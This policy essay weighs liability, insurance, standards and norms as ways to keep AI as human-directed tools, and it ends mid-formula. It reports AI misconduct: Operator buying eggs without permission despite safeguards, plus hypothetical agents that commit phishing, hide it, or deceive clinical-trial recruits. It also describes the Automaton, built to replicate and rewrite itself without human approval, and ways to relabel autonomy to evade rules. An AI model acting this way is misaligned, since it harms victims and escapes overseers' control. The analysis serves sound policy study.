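# Keeping AI a Tool Without a Central Ban: Liability, Insurance, Standards and Norms Against Autonomous Agents

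## What is tool-only AI, and who wants it without a central ban?

Tool-only AI is a proposal that developers build Tool AI and refrain from building autonomous agents. Tool AI acts when a person asks and stays within what that person has approved. Autonomous agents are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. Some supporters want governments to enforce this tool-only norm. Others distrust central licensing, under which nobody may build or release a system without prior permission from a public authority, so they need another way to get developers to follow the norm.

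A customer who wants a cheaper electricity contract can use AI as a tool or as an agent. In the tool version, she asks the AI for a table comparing tariffs, picks a tariff and asks the AI to fill in the application. She reads it over, sees that it commits her to two years, changes that to one and sends the form herself. In the agent version, she types a single instruction, to lower her electricity bill, and gives the agent access to her email and bank account. The agent compares the tariffs and takes the two-year deal because it is cheapest, but she doesn't find out about the two years until she moves house. The agent also cancels the old contract, pays the exit fee and keeps watching for better offers.

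The same underlying model could do both jobs. The agent does more between human checks, so a mistake can spread further before anyone can catch it. It also saved her an evening, and that time saving is most of its appeal.

### Tools now, something closer later

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that the rise of AI is less like the invention of the printing press than like the rare events in which one kind of mind overtakes another. He worries about human extinction, but also that even a friendly superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would leave humans with nothing to decide. When he asked people to name a fictional future with superintelligent AI that they would like to live in, most chose Iain Banks's Culture novels. Buterin reads those books as depicting a world where machines run everything and humans are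 pets.

The obvious alternative is the Star Trek model, where very capable computers take orders from ordinary people. Buterin thinks it would not last because societies that let machines decide would outcompete those that insisted on human control. Even without that competition, he thinks a machine might persuade people to free it, as an adult legally enslaved to an eight-year-old probably could persuade the child.

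Buterin proposes keeping people involved at each step. Most image generators in 2023 took one instruction and then did the rest. Buterin preferred something like an AI Photoshop, in which the artist and the AI take turns working on a draft. He argues that human feedback at each step reduces the incentive to hand high-level planning to the AI, which makes the AI less likely to do something nobody wanted. The proposal also gives developers something to build, whereas much of the AI safety movement had only told them to stop.

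Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, restated the plan in three stages. The first, for today, is to build AI as tools and avoid building highly autonomous agents. The second is to tighten the feedback between people and machines with virtual reality, sensors that read muscle signals, and brain-computer interfaces. The last is a superintelligence that closely combines machines and humans. Buterin wants AI to be a "mecha suit" for the mind, like the piloted robots of Japanese science fiction, rather than a new form of self-sustaining intelligent life.

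The first stage is therefore temporary. Buterin expects someone to build a superintelligence eventually, unless a world government polices every small group with a few graphics chips, and he expects that people working tools by hand could not keep up with it. The plan is easier to defend because the norm has to hold only for years, not forever. But the argument against Star Trek also applies to this first stage. If competition puts societies that insist on human control at a disadvantage, it will do the same to developers who insist on it. The later stages may also never come. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin in 2024 for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, suspects that merging with AI is a vain hope.

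Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, draws the line differently. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) considers the usual definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), human-level AI, useless because it doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. Aguirre instead defines AGI as the combination of autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Full AGI has all three at or above the level of the most capable humans. Tool AI, in Aguirre's sense, can be extremely capable, but it must not combine all three properties, and people must be able to control it to a degree that matches its power.

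Aguirre's definition permits some autonomy. A program that could only switch electricity tariffs would count as a tool even if it ran unattended for years, because it is so narrow. A general-purpose assistant doing the same task with the customer's bank login would be much nearer the overlap. Buterin's test, which depends on how often a person gets to respond, would count against both. When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, autonomy lagged behind the other properties, though companies were already calling 2025 the "year of the agent".

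Aguirre, who does not share the distrust of central power, wants governments to set the limits, partly through legal caps on computing power. But strict liability for developers who combine all three properties could be adopted without his other proposals. It would come with safe harbors, which exempt developers of more limited and controllable systems from that liability.

### Why d/acc distrusts the center

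Buterin's reluctance to follow Aguirre's approach comes from a wider program, defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, which he expands as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Like the rival effective accelerationists (e/acc), d/acc supporters want to develop technology faster, but they choose which technologies to speed up, favoring those that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. "Decentralized and democratic" means doing this without handing more power to central authorities. Typical d/acc projects include air filters, cheap virus tests and open-source vaccines, which let a city stop an epidemic with less compulsion. Buterin thinks free and decentralized societies generally do best where defense is easy, as it was in Switzerland because of the mountains.

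Buterin distrusts central control for several reasons. He holds that the danger often starts at the center, and gives Covid as the example: research funded by major governments may have caused the pandemic, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. In 2023 he argued that AI that reads surveillance data could remove the limits that distance and scarce attention once placed on a bad ruler's reach. He told 80,000 Hours that putting all power into one safety organization would create a "Big Brother from which there is no escape". He also argues that governments would exempt their own militaries from any safety rule, and he considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. He trusts private guardians no more than governments. In 2023 the five-person board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tried to dismiss its chief executive on grounds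 it would not disclose. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) extends the criticism to AI companies that want to race ahead because they consider themselves the responsible ones.

Weak evidence suggests that other people feel the same way. In November 2023 Buterin ran polls on three social media platforms, asking whether people would prefer a single body to have advanced AI to itself for ten years, or a ten-year delay for everyone. The body was a company, a government or a multinational organization, depending on the poll. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. The samples were small and presumably full of people who already followed Buterin.

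The respondents also rejected a monopoly but accepted a delay, which is a little awkward for anyone who thinks d/acc opposes all restriction. Buterin noticed this and wondered whether an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research might be more popular than licensing a few firms to do it. He describes d/acc as willing to accept government intervention where cultural pressure fails. He seems to object more to a body that picks who may build than to a rule that binds everybody equally.

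### The Automaton quarrel

The norm gained a specific target in February 2026. On February 17, Sigil Wen, a developer whose company Conway sells computing to AI agents, announced the Automaton, an AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human", according to CryptoRank's *'This is wrong,' Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI*.

The project's public documentation, Conway Research's *Automaton*, describes how the program works. When it first starts, the program creates a cryptocurrency wallet, and a person writes its opening instruction. It then repeatedly decides what to do, does it and observes the result. It can run commands on a server, register web domains and make payments. It pays for its own computing. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops inessential tasks, then looks for revenue anywhere it can. It stops when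 the balance reaches zero. A successful automaton rents another server, funds a new wallet, writes an opening instruction for a copy of itself and lets the copy run. An automaton can also rewrite most of its own code.

Every copy of the program inherits three fixed laws, and the highest, never to harm a human, ranks above survival. The creator may audit every change, but only after it is made. No step requires a person's approval, and the laws depend on the program's own judgment of what counts as harm.

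It is less clear how well any of this worked. In *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, Christopher (2026) pointed out that the components already existed and that Wen's contribution was to join them under the constraint that an agent must earn or stop, which makes survival the design goal instead of finishing a task. Christopher added that nobody had yet verified whether Conway's computing market could deliver at scale. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with Wen, describes thousands of agents already running, some of them using up $1,000 of server credit within minutes.

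Buterin replied on February 19, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026). "Bro, this is wrong," he began. He mainly objected that the project lengthened the "feedback distance" between humans and AIs. He wrote that this produces slop instead of anything useful for now, and maximizes the risk of an irreversible outcome once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous. He also disputed the claim that the Automaton was sovereign, since it ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought progress would come whatever anyone did, and that the task was to choose its direction.

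According to TBPN Digest, Wen argues that building autonomous AI in the open is safer than building it in private. Nader Dabit, a software developer whom Christopher cites, added that crypto has always advanced through strange experiments. Christopher also wanted more of them, in controlled settings. Openness has some value because outsiders can read the code and study how it fails, but it does not restore human oversight of a copy that is already running.

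By Aguirre's definition, the Automaton is about as autonomous as a designer could make it, and it is highly general because it runs on general-purpose models. Its intelligence depends on which models it can pay to use, so it becomes more dangerous each time a better one goes on sale, even if Wen never changes the code again.

### Five routes and some basic law

People who want to do more than argue, which was all Buterin could do with Wen, but who don't want a licensing authority, have five options. Liability makes someone pay for the harm an agent does. Compulsory insurance requires anyone who takes up a risky activity to hold a set amount of cover first, so an insurer must price the risk. Technical standards are written specifications, such as a requirement that a system ask before it spends money, that buyers, insurers and courts can measure a product against. Professional norms are restraints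 that researchers and engineers uphold among themselves, whether or not a law backs them. Abstention is a developer's decision not to build agents, or an employee's decision to quit over them.

Lawyers classify such rules by when they apply. Some apply before anyone acts, such as a driving test, a building permit or a license to release a model. Others apply only after harm, when a victim sues for damages. Rules of the first kind require an authority that knows in advance what is dangerous. A lawsuit requires only an injury, a defendant and a court, which is why it appeals to people who distrust authorities. Its weakness is that it comes after the harm, which is too late for a catastrophe that nobody can undo. Compulsory insurance combines both kinds, because people must buy cover before they act and the insurer pays out afterward.

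Liability comes in two main forms. Under negligence, a defendant pays only if they failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they pay for the harm they caused however careful they were. Suppose a firm runs an agent with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of doing $100 million of damage, an expected loss of $100,000 a year. For $30,000 a year, the firm can add checks that cut the chance to 1 in 5,000 and the expected loss to $20,000. A court would probably find the firm careless if it went without them. Under negligence, the firm buys the checks and owes nothing if the disaster happens anyway, so the potential victims bear the remaining $20,000 of expected loss. Under strict liability, the firm still buys the checks, because they save it $80,000 a year in expected damages, but it also bears the remaining $20,000. If a tool could do the same job with almost no risk, only strict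 liability would make the firm count that $20,000 as a cost of using the agent.

All of this assumes that the firm can pay. If it has only $5 million in assets, the most it can lose is $5 million. Under strict liability, the checks would then save it $4,000 a year but still cost $30,000, so it would skip them. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, meaning that it can't pay the damages a court could award. Damages beyond what it can pay don't deter it.

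The Automaton comes close to the extreme case. A victim cannot sue a program, and its wallet may be nearly empty by the time anyone traces the damage. Christopher notes that Conway's computing market requires no account or proof of identity, so the human who wrote the opening instruction may be hard to find. Buterin concedes that users may be poor or anonymous, and looks for someone who can pay among the companies that build and offer the models.

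## What would the norm forbid, and how strong is the pull to break it?

People have to be able to recognize an autonomous agent before they can sue, insure or shun a developer for building one. The electricity customer could do so easily because they were sitting at the keyboard. An insurer or a rival firm has less evidence, mostly a marketing page, a settings menu and whatever it can learn by trying the product.

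### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, offer a scale based on the user's role. They define autonomy as how far the designers meant an agent to run without its user, and they treat it as the developer's choice, separate from capability. To show that autonomy can vary while capability stays the same, they imagine changing only the user's role for an agent with a fixed model, fixed tools and a single request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

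At level 1 the user is an operator. She plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms, summarizes a report when she clicks a button and completes her code. It acts only when she asks or approves. At level 2 she is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, she rewrites it, and they split the work, perhaps with the agent reading reports while she analyzes data. She can take over any part of its work at any time. At level 3 she is a consultant. The agent leads, shows her its plan and asks which literature deserves a closer look. She can pause it and request changes, but she may have no way to take over.

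A level 4 agent shows the user its plan only to inform her. It returns to her when it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action she listed beforehand as needing her approval. A level 5 agent works around every obstacle by itself, and the user can only read its log or press an emergency off switch. Among systems available in mid-2025, Feng and colleagues put Microsoft Copilot at level 1, Google's Gemini Deep Research at level 3, the programming agent Devin at level 4 and The AI Scientist, which automates research, at level 5.

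Level 1 is clearly Tool AI, and levels 4 and 5 are clearly autonomous agents. Levels 2 and 3 are harder to classify. A level 3 agent may stay within a plan that a person approved, as a tool should, and still take dozens of steps that nobody approved individually. Buterin's AI Photoshop, where the artist and the AI take turns, sounds like level 2, so he would probably object to level 3. A norm against level 3 and above would have ruled out some well-known products in 2025.

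A developer could also choose a scale that rates its agent as less autonomous. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes a scale whose top level requires an AI to perform all tasks without oversight, and it states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Under Feng and colleagues' scale, fully autonomous agents existed by June 2025.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and cites the similar scale for self-driving cars as evidence that regulation can be based on such levels. But the big programming agents operate at more than one level. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists modes in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that range from planning a job with the user to scheduled background work, where a person steps in only when something fails. Whoever writes a rule would have to decide whether it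 applies to the most autonomous setting available or to the one a customer picks.

### Four places to draw the line

The obvious rule is that a person must approve each action. An outsider could run the product and see whether it stops to ask for approval. Feng and colleagues sketch a fuller test, in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. The testers then add human help, starting with simple approvals, until the agent succeeds, and they assign its autonomy level based on the help it needed. This can mislead, because an agent that fails alone through incompetence would look less autonomous than it is.

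Relabeling is easy here because an "action" has no fixed size. A developer can call a 200-step plan one action and get approval for all of it with one click. Feng and colleagues also worry about rubber-stamping. They point out that a level 4 agent that can earn money after a simple approval is about as risky as a level 5 agent that earns money without approval.

Users loosen the rule too. Claude Code asks for approval by default, but new users turn on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions and very experienced users in over 40%, according to Anthropic's usage data as summarized on the wiki jc-aiwiki. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They have moved from approving the agent's actions to watching them, which may be decent supervision but would still break the rule.

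A limit on unattended work, say ten minutes, looks more objective. The developer's logs would show a breach, though an outsider would need access to them. But clock time is a poor guide to how much an agent has done. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the AI testing group METR, instead measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes with a given reliability, such as half the time. An agent might finish a job that would take a person four hours well within a ten-minute limit. A limit in human hours would fix this, but someone would have to estimate the hours, and a developer could split a long job into short ones that start each other.

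Permissions are easier to see from outside, since a program has to request access to an email or bank account, but they don't measure autonomy. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a program that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has a lot of autonomy and very little power to act. Limiting permissions still makes sense because it limits the damage a program can do. A developer could get around a cap by replacing one broad agent with ten narrow ones that call each other, or by requesting a single permission, control of the web browser, that covers nearly everything else. Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI, so the norm would have to specify a human user. Otherwise, an agent that takes orders from another agent all day could count as level 1.

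Spending money and self-copying leave traces with third parties, because a payment network or a server company has to carry them out. A rule against an agent doing either on its own behalf would cover the Automaton, but not most of the agents that people use for work. A milder form of copying is common, since programming agents launch subagents to handle parts of a job, and a developer could call any copy a subagent. A workable test might be whether the copy keeps running after the user closes her account.

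So the rule that third parties could enforce best would not cover most autonomous agents, while compliance with the approval rule, the closest to what Buterin wants, depends on what customers do after the sale. Outsiders also lack basic facts about agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the controls and safety features of 30 widely used agents, began because nobody clearly knew who developed the most impactful ones or where people deployed them.

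### Why tools tend to become agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people would not stick to tool AIs, partly for economic reasons and partly because of how AI learns.

The economic half of the argument starts with the fact that human checking slows the work down, and removing it gives a larger relative speedup as the AI gets faster. Suppose a job takes 30 minutes of AI work and 30 minutes of human checking. Dropping the human makes it twice as fast. If a better AI does its part in one minute, dropping the human cuts the job from 31 minutes to one. Gwern's own example is high-frequency trading, where a firm that kept a person in the loop could not compete.

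Human checks may also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among the computer's suggestions. By Gwern's account, from about 2007 players increasingly won because their human opponent had made a mistake, sometimes just a misclick. Customers also mostly want the result. People use Google Maps to get somewhere, and many would rather not drive at all. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the best plan may recommend using itself as an agent, since it is the most capable resource its owner has.

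Gwern's argument about learning is that an AI that can choose its data, its experiments and how long to think about each problem will learn more than one that takes whatever people give it. A robot arm can learn to grip by trying something, seeing what nearly worked and trying again, but recordings of random movements would hardly ever show it a successful grip. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, and became superhuman only after playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so with enough training it should never do worse than a tool.

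I'd be less worried about this half if I wanted the norm to hold.

Developers can use agent-like training to make a tool, because choosing training examples is very different from managing someone's bank account. AlphaGo, for example, played itself during training, but its developers could still have sold a program that only suggested moves. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, objects that training AIs to be more effective also makes them more driven, whatever their engineers intend. Training and use also overlap in AI research, where a lab whose agents run experiments around the clock can learn faster than one whose staff approve every step.

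Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which Gwern lists as an opposing view, predicts that narrow tools will win economically anyway.

### What agents did in 2026

The evidence since then mostly favors Gwern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents finished research tasks without human help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of the rise may come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate also varied by type of work, from 79%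 for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Agents ran for an average of more than 45 hours a day per researcher, the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays. Nobody could approve every action in that much work. The median researcher's use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and such spending has been doubling roughly every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. This is among the most direct published estimates of how much people would lose by abstaining from agents.

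People still steer much of the work. An earlier OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention.

Agents have also spread well beyond AI labs. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that by May, 80.6% of sampled individual Codex users had given it at least one task that would take a person more than 30 minutes, and 25.6% had given it one that would take more than eight hours. The number of individual users who are not software developers grew 137-fold in less than a year. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

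Much of this use is less autonomous than it sounds. The median turn in Claude Code, the stretch of work before the agent stops, lasts about 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki. A norm that restricted only long unattended runs might not affect most customers. But between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, and they grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. Anthropic infers that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them, so the pull to break the norm could grow even without better models.

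### Why restraint depends on rivals

A simple game shows why a developer might build agents even if it would prefer a world of tools. Suppose two firms each choose between the two, and one firm's yearly profit, in billions of dollars, depends on both choices:

| | Rival builds tools | Rival builds agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm builds tools** | 10 | 1 |
| **Firm builds agents** | 14 | 6 |

If both firms build agents, each earns 6 instead of the 10 it would earn if both built tools, because competition passes the time savings on to customers and both firms pay for more accidents. But a firm that builds agents earns 14 instead of 10 if its rival builds tools, and 6 instead of 1 if its rival builds agents, so both firms build them. A firm that abstained alone would lose money relative to building agents, without keeping agents off the market.

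Suppose that lawsuits or insurance premiums add $4.5 billion a year to the cost of building agents. If the rival builds tools, the firm would make only $9.5 billion from agents, less than it would make from tools, so it stays with tools. If the rival builds agents, the firm would make $1.5 billion from agents and $1 billion from tools, so it builds agents too. Restraint is therefore more profitable only if the rival also holds back, and each firm has to be able to see that the other is doing so. Once the added cost passes $5 billion, tools are more profitable whatever the rival does, and neither firm has to trust the other. If relabeling lets half of all breaches go unpunished, the penalty has to pass $10 billion to have the same effect.

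OpenAI's behavior in September 2026 fits the game. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, while the company described how agents were speeding up its own research. This need not be hypocritical, because a firm can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still expect to lose by slowing down alone.

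A developer that follows the norm may also lose customers and chips to its rivals. A similar shift happened within one company in August 2026, when OpenAI put security restrictions on its Astra models. Over the following week, computing for Astra experiments fell by 59%, and about 85% of the freed computing went to the company's other models.

The payoffs also change over time, because agents help build the next generation of AI. The Rundown AI reports that METR measured Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. A rival that abstained from using agents and kept to the old rate would fall almost eleven months further behind each year. Cotra (2026) warns in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the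 acceleration compounds.

*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that once somebody built agents, good planning tools would accelerate them. So the longer developers kept to the norm while improving their tools, the more one of them would gain by being the first to break it.

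## Can liability make an AI tool a better bargain than an AI agent?

A developer that builds agents while its rivals stick to tools earns more than they do. Liability could cancel that gain by making the developer pay for the harm its agents cause, but only if the developer expects the payments to exceed the extra profit. Payments for the worst accidents often won't be that large, because victims can't collect more money than the developer has.

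### Care and activity

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants liability at the center of AI policy, explained the basic theory in Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). The price an AI company and its customer agree on leaves out any harm the product might do to a stranger. If the company has to compensate the stranger, the harm becomes one of its costs.

That cost can change how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. A driver who expects to pay for accidents will drive more slowly and skip some trips. Economists call these the level of care and the level of activity. For a developer, care means testing an agent, limiting its permissions or adding human checks. Activity means how many agents it runs, or whether it builds agents at all when a tool would do. The tool-only norm limits activity, so a rule that only made developers more careful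 would make agents safer without reducing their number.

In negligence cases, courts mostly look at how carefully someone acted. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. A court would ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether a developer ran the standard safety tests but not whether it should have built the system.

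Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks Weil is wrong about this. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that releasing a dangerous model can itself be careless, just as a drug company is careless if it sells a drug too harmful for anyone to take. Judges tell juries to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, and don't mention the distinction between care and activity levels. Ramakrishnan's argument is convincing for a system so dangerous that nobody should have released it. But supporters of the norm need juries to go further and find a firm careless for selling an ordinary agent, like those its competitors all sell, because a tool would have been somewhat safer. That seems much less likely.

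Strict liability avoids the problem, since the firm pays for the harm whether or not anyone thinks it should have built the agent.

### A $10 billion accident and a $2 billion firm

Suppose an agent would earn a firm $40 million a year more than a tool, after the firm pays for the agent's smaller accidents. The agent also adds a 1% chance each year of a disaster that does $10 billion of harm. This could be a disaster that kills 1,000 people, since US agencies value a life at about $10 million, as Filan notes. The expected harm is $100 million a year, which exceeds the $40 million in extra profit, so society would be better off with the tool.

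The firm, however, has only $2 billion. When it works out what the risk will cost, it multiplies the probability of the disaster by the harm or by its own assets, whichever is smaller:

expected payment = probability × min(harm, assets) = 1% × $2 billion = $20 million

Even under strict liability, the firm expects to come out $20 million a year ahead, so it deploys the agent. The other $80 million of expected harm falls on the victims. This is the judgment-proof problem, and it gets worse as the potential harm grows. If the disaster did $100 billion of harm instead of $10 billion, the firm would still expect to pay $20 million and would make the same choice.

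A firm with more than $4 billion would choose the tool, because 1% of its assets is more than the $40 million it could gain. Strict liability therefore restrains rich firms more than poor ones, which is a problem if startups take the biggest risks. A rich firm might also try to avoid the liability by running the agent from a subsidiary with few assets.

The calculation also depends on how likely the firm thinks a disaster is. If its managers put the yearly chance at 1 in 1,000, they expect to pay only $2 million. Even a firm rich enough to pay for the whole disaster would then expect to pay only $10 million, and would build the agent. Managers may not do the calculation at all. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that they tend to disregard such extreme costs instead of spending money to prevent them.

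Ramakrishnan argues that negligence can produce more care than strict liability when a firm can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a firm could halve the risk of disaster by spending $15 million a year on human checks, sparing society $50 million a year in expected harm. Under strict liability, the checks would save the firm only $10 million of its $20 million in expected liability, so it wouldn't buy them. Under negligence, it would buy them if a court would accept them as reasonable care, because they would then save it the full $20 million. Ramakrishnan adds that negligence gives a firm's lawyers an argument for safety inside the company.

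But the firm still builds the agent, which earns it $25 million a year more than the tool even after paying for the checks. A court could rule that releasing the agent at all is careless. The firm would then owe damages with or without the checks, just as under strict liability, so it would skip the checks and release the agent anyway. No rule about fault can get this firm to choose the tool, because the most it can lose is too small.

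Making a firm pay for all the harm can also deter it from choosing an agent that would benefit society overall. Suppose the agent finds flaws in widely used software, and that this is worth $80 million a year to people who pay the firm nothing. The agent's benefits would then total $120 million, more than the $100 million of expected harm, but the firm would still choose the tool because it collects only $40 million of those benefits. This problem is one of Ramakrishnan's main reasons for preferring negligence. The problem is small if, as Weil (2024) holds in *The limits of liability*, developers and their customers capture most of the benefits of more capable AI while outsiders bear most of the risk.

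### Who should pay?

Buterin would make users liable first, because they decide exactly how to use the AI, while the link between how a developer builds a model and how people use it is often unclear. Users who are liable for what their AI does will want products that keep responding to them, the "mecha suits" he hopes developers will build. He also worries that companies, if they were liable, might protect themselves by no longer releasing their models openly, demanding identity documents, watching their customers or shutting out whole regions of the world.

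Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, imagines a case that is harder for this view. A user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and hides what it has done. The user could not have prevented or noticed this with reasonable care, so Weil would make the developer pay. Buterin could answer that this is a reason to hold the user liable. Someone who had to pay for whatever the agent did might never give it such an open-ended instruction, and might ask a tool for a business plan instead. But that only works if users know what agents tend to do, and the developer is much more likely to know that.

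The classic objection is that users can't pay for the damage. Suppose the firm in the example has 10,000 business customers, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of setting off the disaster, which adds up to the 1%. If each customer has $5 million, its expected loss is $5 a year ($50,000 across all customers), which is too little to make it give up a useful agent.

Buterin replies that people overstate this. Some users are too small to be worth suing, but the average customer of an AI developer isn't, so developers would still want to offer products that won't get their customers sued. They could also promise to cover customers' losses, as cloud computing companies already do for low-risk uses, according to Ball. But the Future of Life Institute complains in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that developers also use contracts to push liability onto smaller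 firms that can't test or fix the model.

Buterin's reply works for everyday accidents. A customer with $5 million can pay for $1 million in misdirected payments, so it will look for a product that doesn't misdirect them. The reply fails for the disaster, because only the customer that set it off would have to pay. Even if all 10,000 customers had $1 billion each, their expected payments would total $10 million a year, half of what the $2 billion firm would expect to pay if it were liable.

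Buterin accepts that somebody with money needs a reason to be careful, so he would also hold deployers and developers liable. He compares this to a tax on control. Companies may build things they don't control, but those that keep control must use some of it, say 20%, for the public's purposes. A company that hosts its own model would have a greater obligation than one that releases an open-weight model and can no longer influence how people use it.

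A hosted service can keep logs of what its model did. Ramakrishnan points out that victims of an open-weight model may struggle to prove which model harmed them, so fear of lawsuits can push a developer toward releasing open weights, the riskier choice. That developer would also escape a tax on control.

Holding several companies liable together helps with the judgment-proof problem. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full amount from any responsible party, and the parties then divide the cost among themselves. If a deployer with $3 billion is liable alongside the firm, victims can collect $5 billion. The two companies then expect to pay $50 million a year, more than the $40 million the agent adds, so together they would do better with the tool. In the discussion under Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil estimates that joint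 liability raises the amount victims can collect by less than a factor of ten. That increase is enough for the $10 billion disaster, but it would do little about one that cost trillions.

Buterin also suggests holding liable the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks on its way to causing a catastrophe. Power companies and laboratories would then have a strong reason to secure their systems. The idea fits d/acc well because it strengthens defense without putting anyone in charge, but it gives developers no extra reason to choose tools over agents.

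### Liability that depends on autonomy

All of these rules would treat an agent and a tool the same way if they did the same damage. Aguirre would make the rule depend on autonomy, by reserving strict, joint and several liability for systems that are autonomous, general and intelligent. A developer whose system lacks any one of the three traits could claim a safe harbor and face only ordinary liability for fault. A trustworthy but limited personal assistant would qualify because it is weak, and a self-driving car because it is narrow, though the car would still have to follow the existing rules for cars. A highly intelligent general-purpose system would qualify if it could do very little without direct human involvement.

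The passive safe harbor is the closest thing in any of these schemes to a legal reward for building Tool AI. But Aguirre requires the system to stay passive "even under modest modification", and many of today's tools run on models that a programmer can turn into agents by adding a short program that keeps prompting them. A strict reading of the rule would deny those tools the safe harbor and give their developers less reason to keep them as tools. A looser reading would let in products that a customer could turn into agents in an afternoon.

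A developer could also escape strict liability by using little enough computing power, or by showing that the expected harm is negligible, which would exempt even a very capable agent. An agency or an auditor it has approved would have to accept the developer's case for every exemption except the one based on computing power, so the scheme needs some central authority.

Moving the agent from ordinary to strict liability isn't enough in this example, because the firm still has only $2 billion to lose. Aguirre would therefore make executives and board members personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A prison sentence deters an executive even if the company is broke. He would also let judges halt dangerous work before it hurts anyone.

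Gross negligence is a high bar, however. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, despite safeguards OpenAI had built in to prevent such purchases. Haykel concludes that agents can do harm even when nobody was grossly negligent in designing them. Executives whose agents fail this way would face little risk of liability under that standard.

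Even Aguirre's own Future of Life Institute did not single out autonomy in the model bill it published in July 2026, which would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes. According to the institute's summary, the bill would apply to general-purpose models that are capable of catastrophic harm and took a great deal of computing power to train. Aguirre does not expect liability to be enough, and wants regulators to take over preventing large-scale harm.

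### Paying for near misses

Weil would address the judgment-proof problem by making firms pay for disasters that nearly happened. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of a company that puts an AI in charge of a clinical trial for a risky drug. The AI can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining, and some of them get sick and sue. The company can afford to compensate them, but it deployed an AI that would deceive people, and the result could be far worse next time. Weil would have the court add punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, to cover the expected cost of disasters too big for anyone to pay for.

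In the example of the $2 billion firm, $80 million a year of expected harm goes unpaid. If near misses happen in 10% of years, the court would have to award $800 million for each one to make up the difference. The firm would then expect to pay $80 million a year for near misses and $20 million for the disaster itself. The total of $100 million equals society's expected loss and is far more than the $40 million that the agent adds, so the firm would build the tool.

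Weil has a formula for dividing the punitive damages among the victims:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

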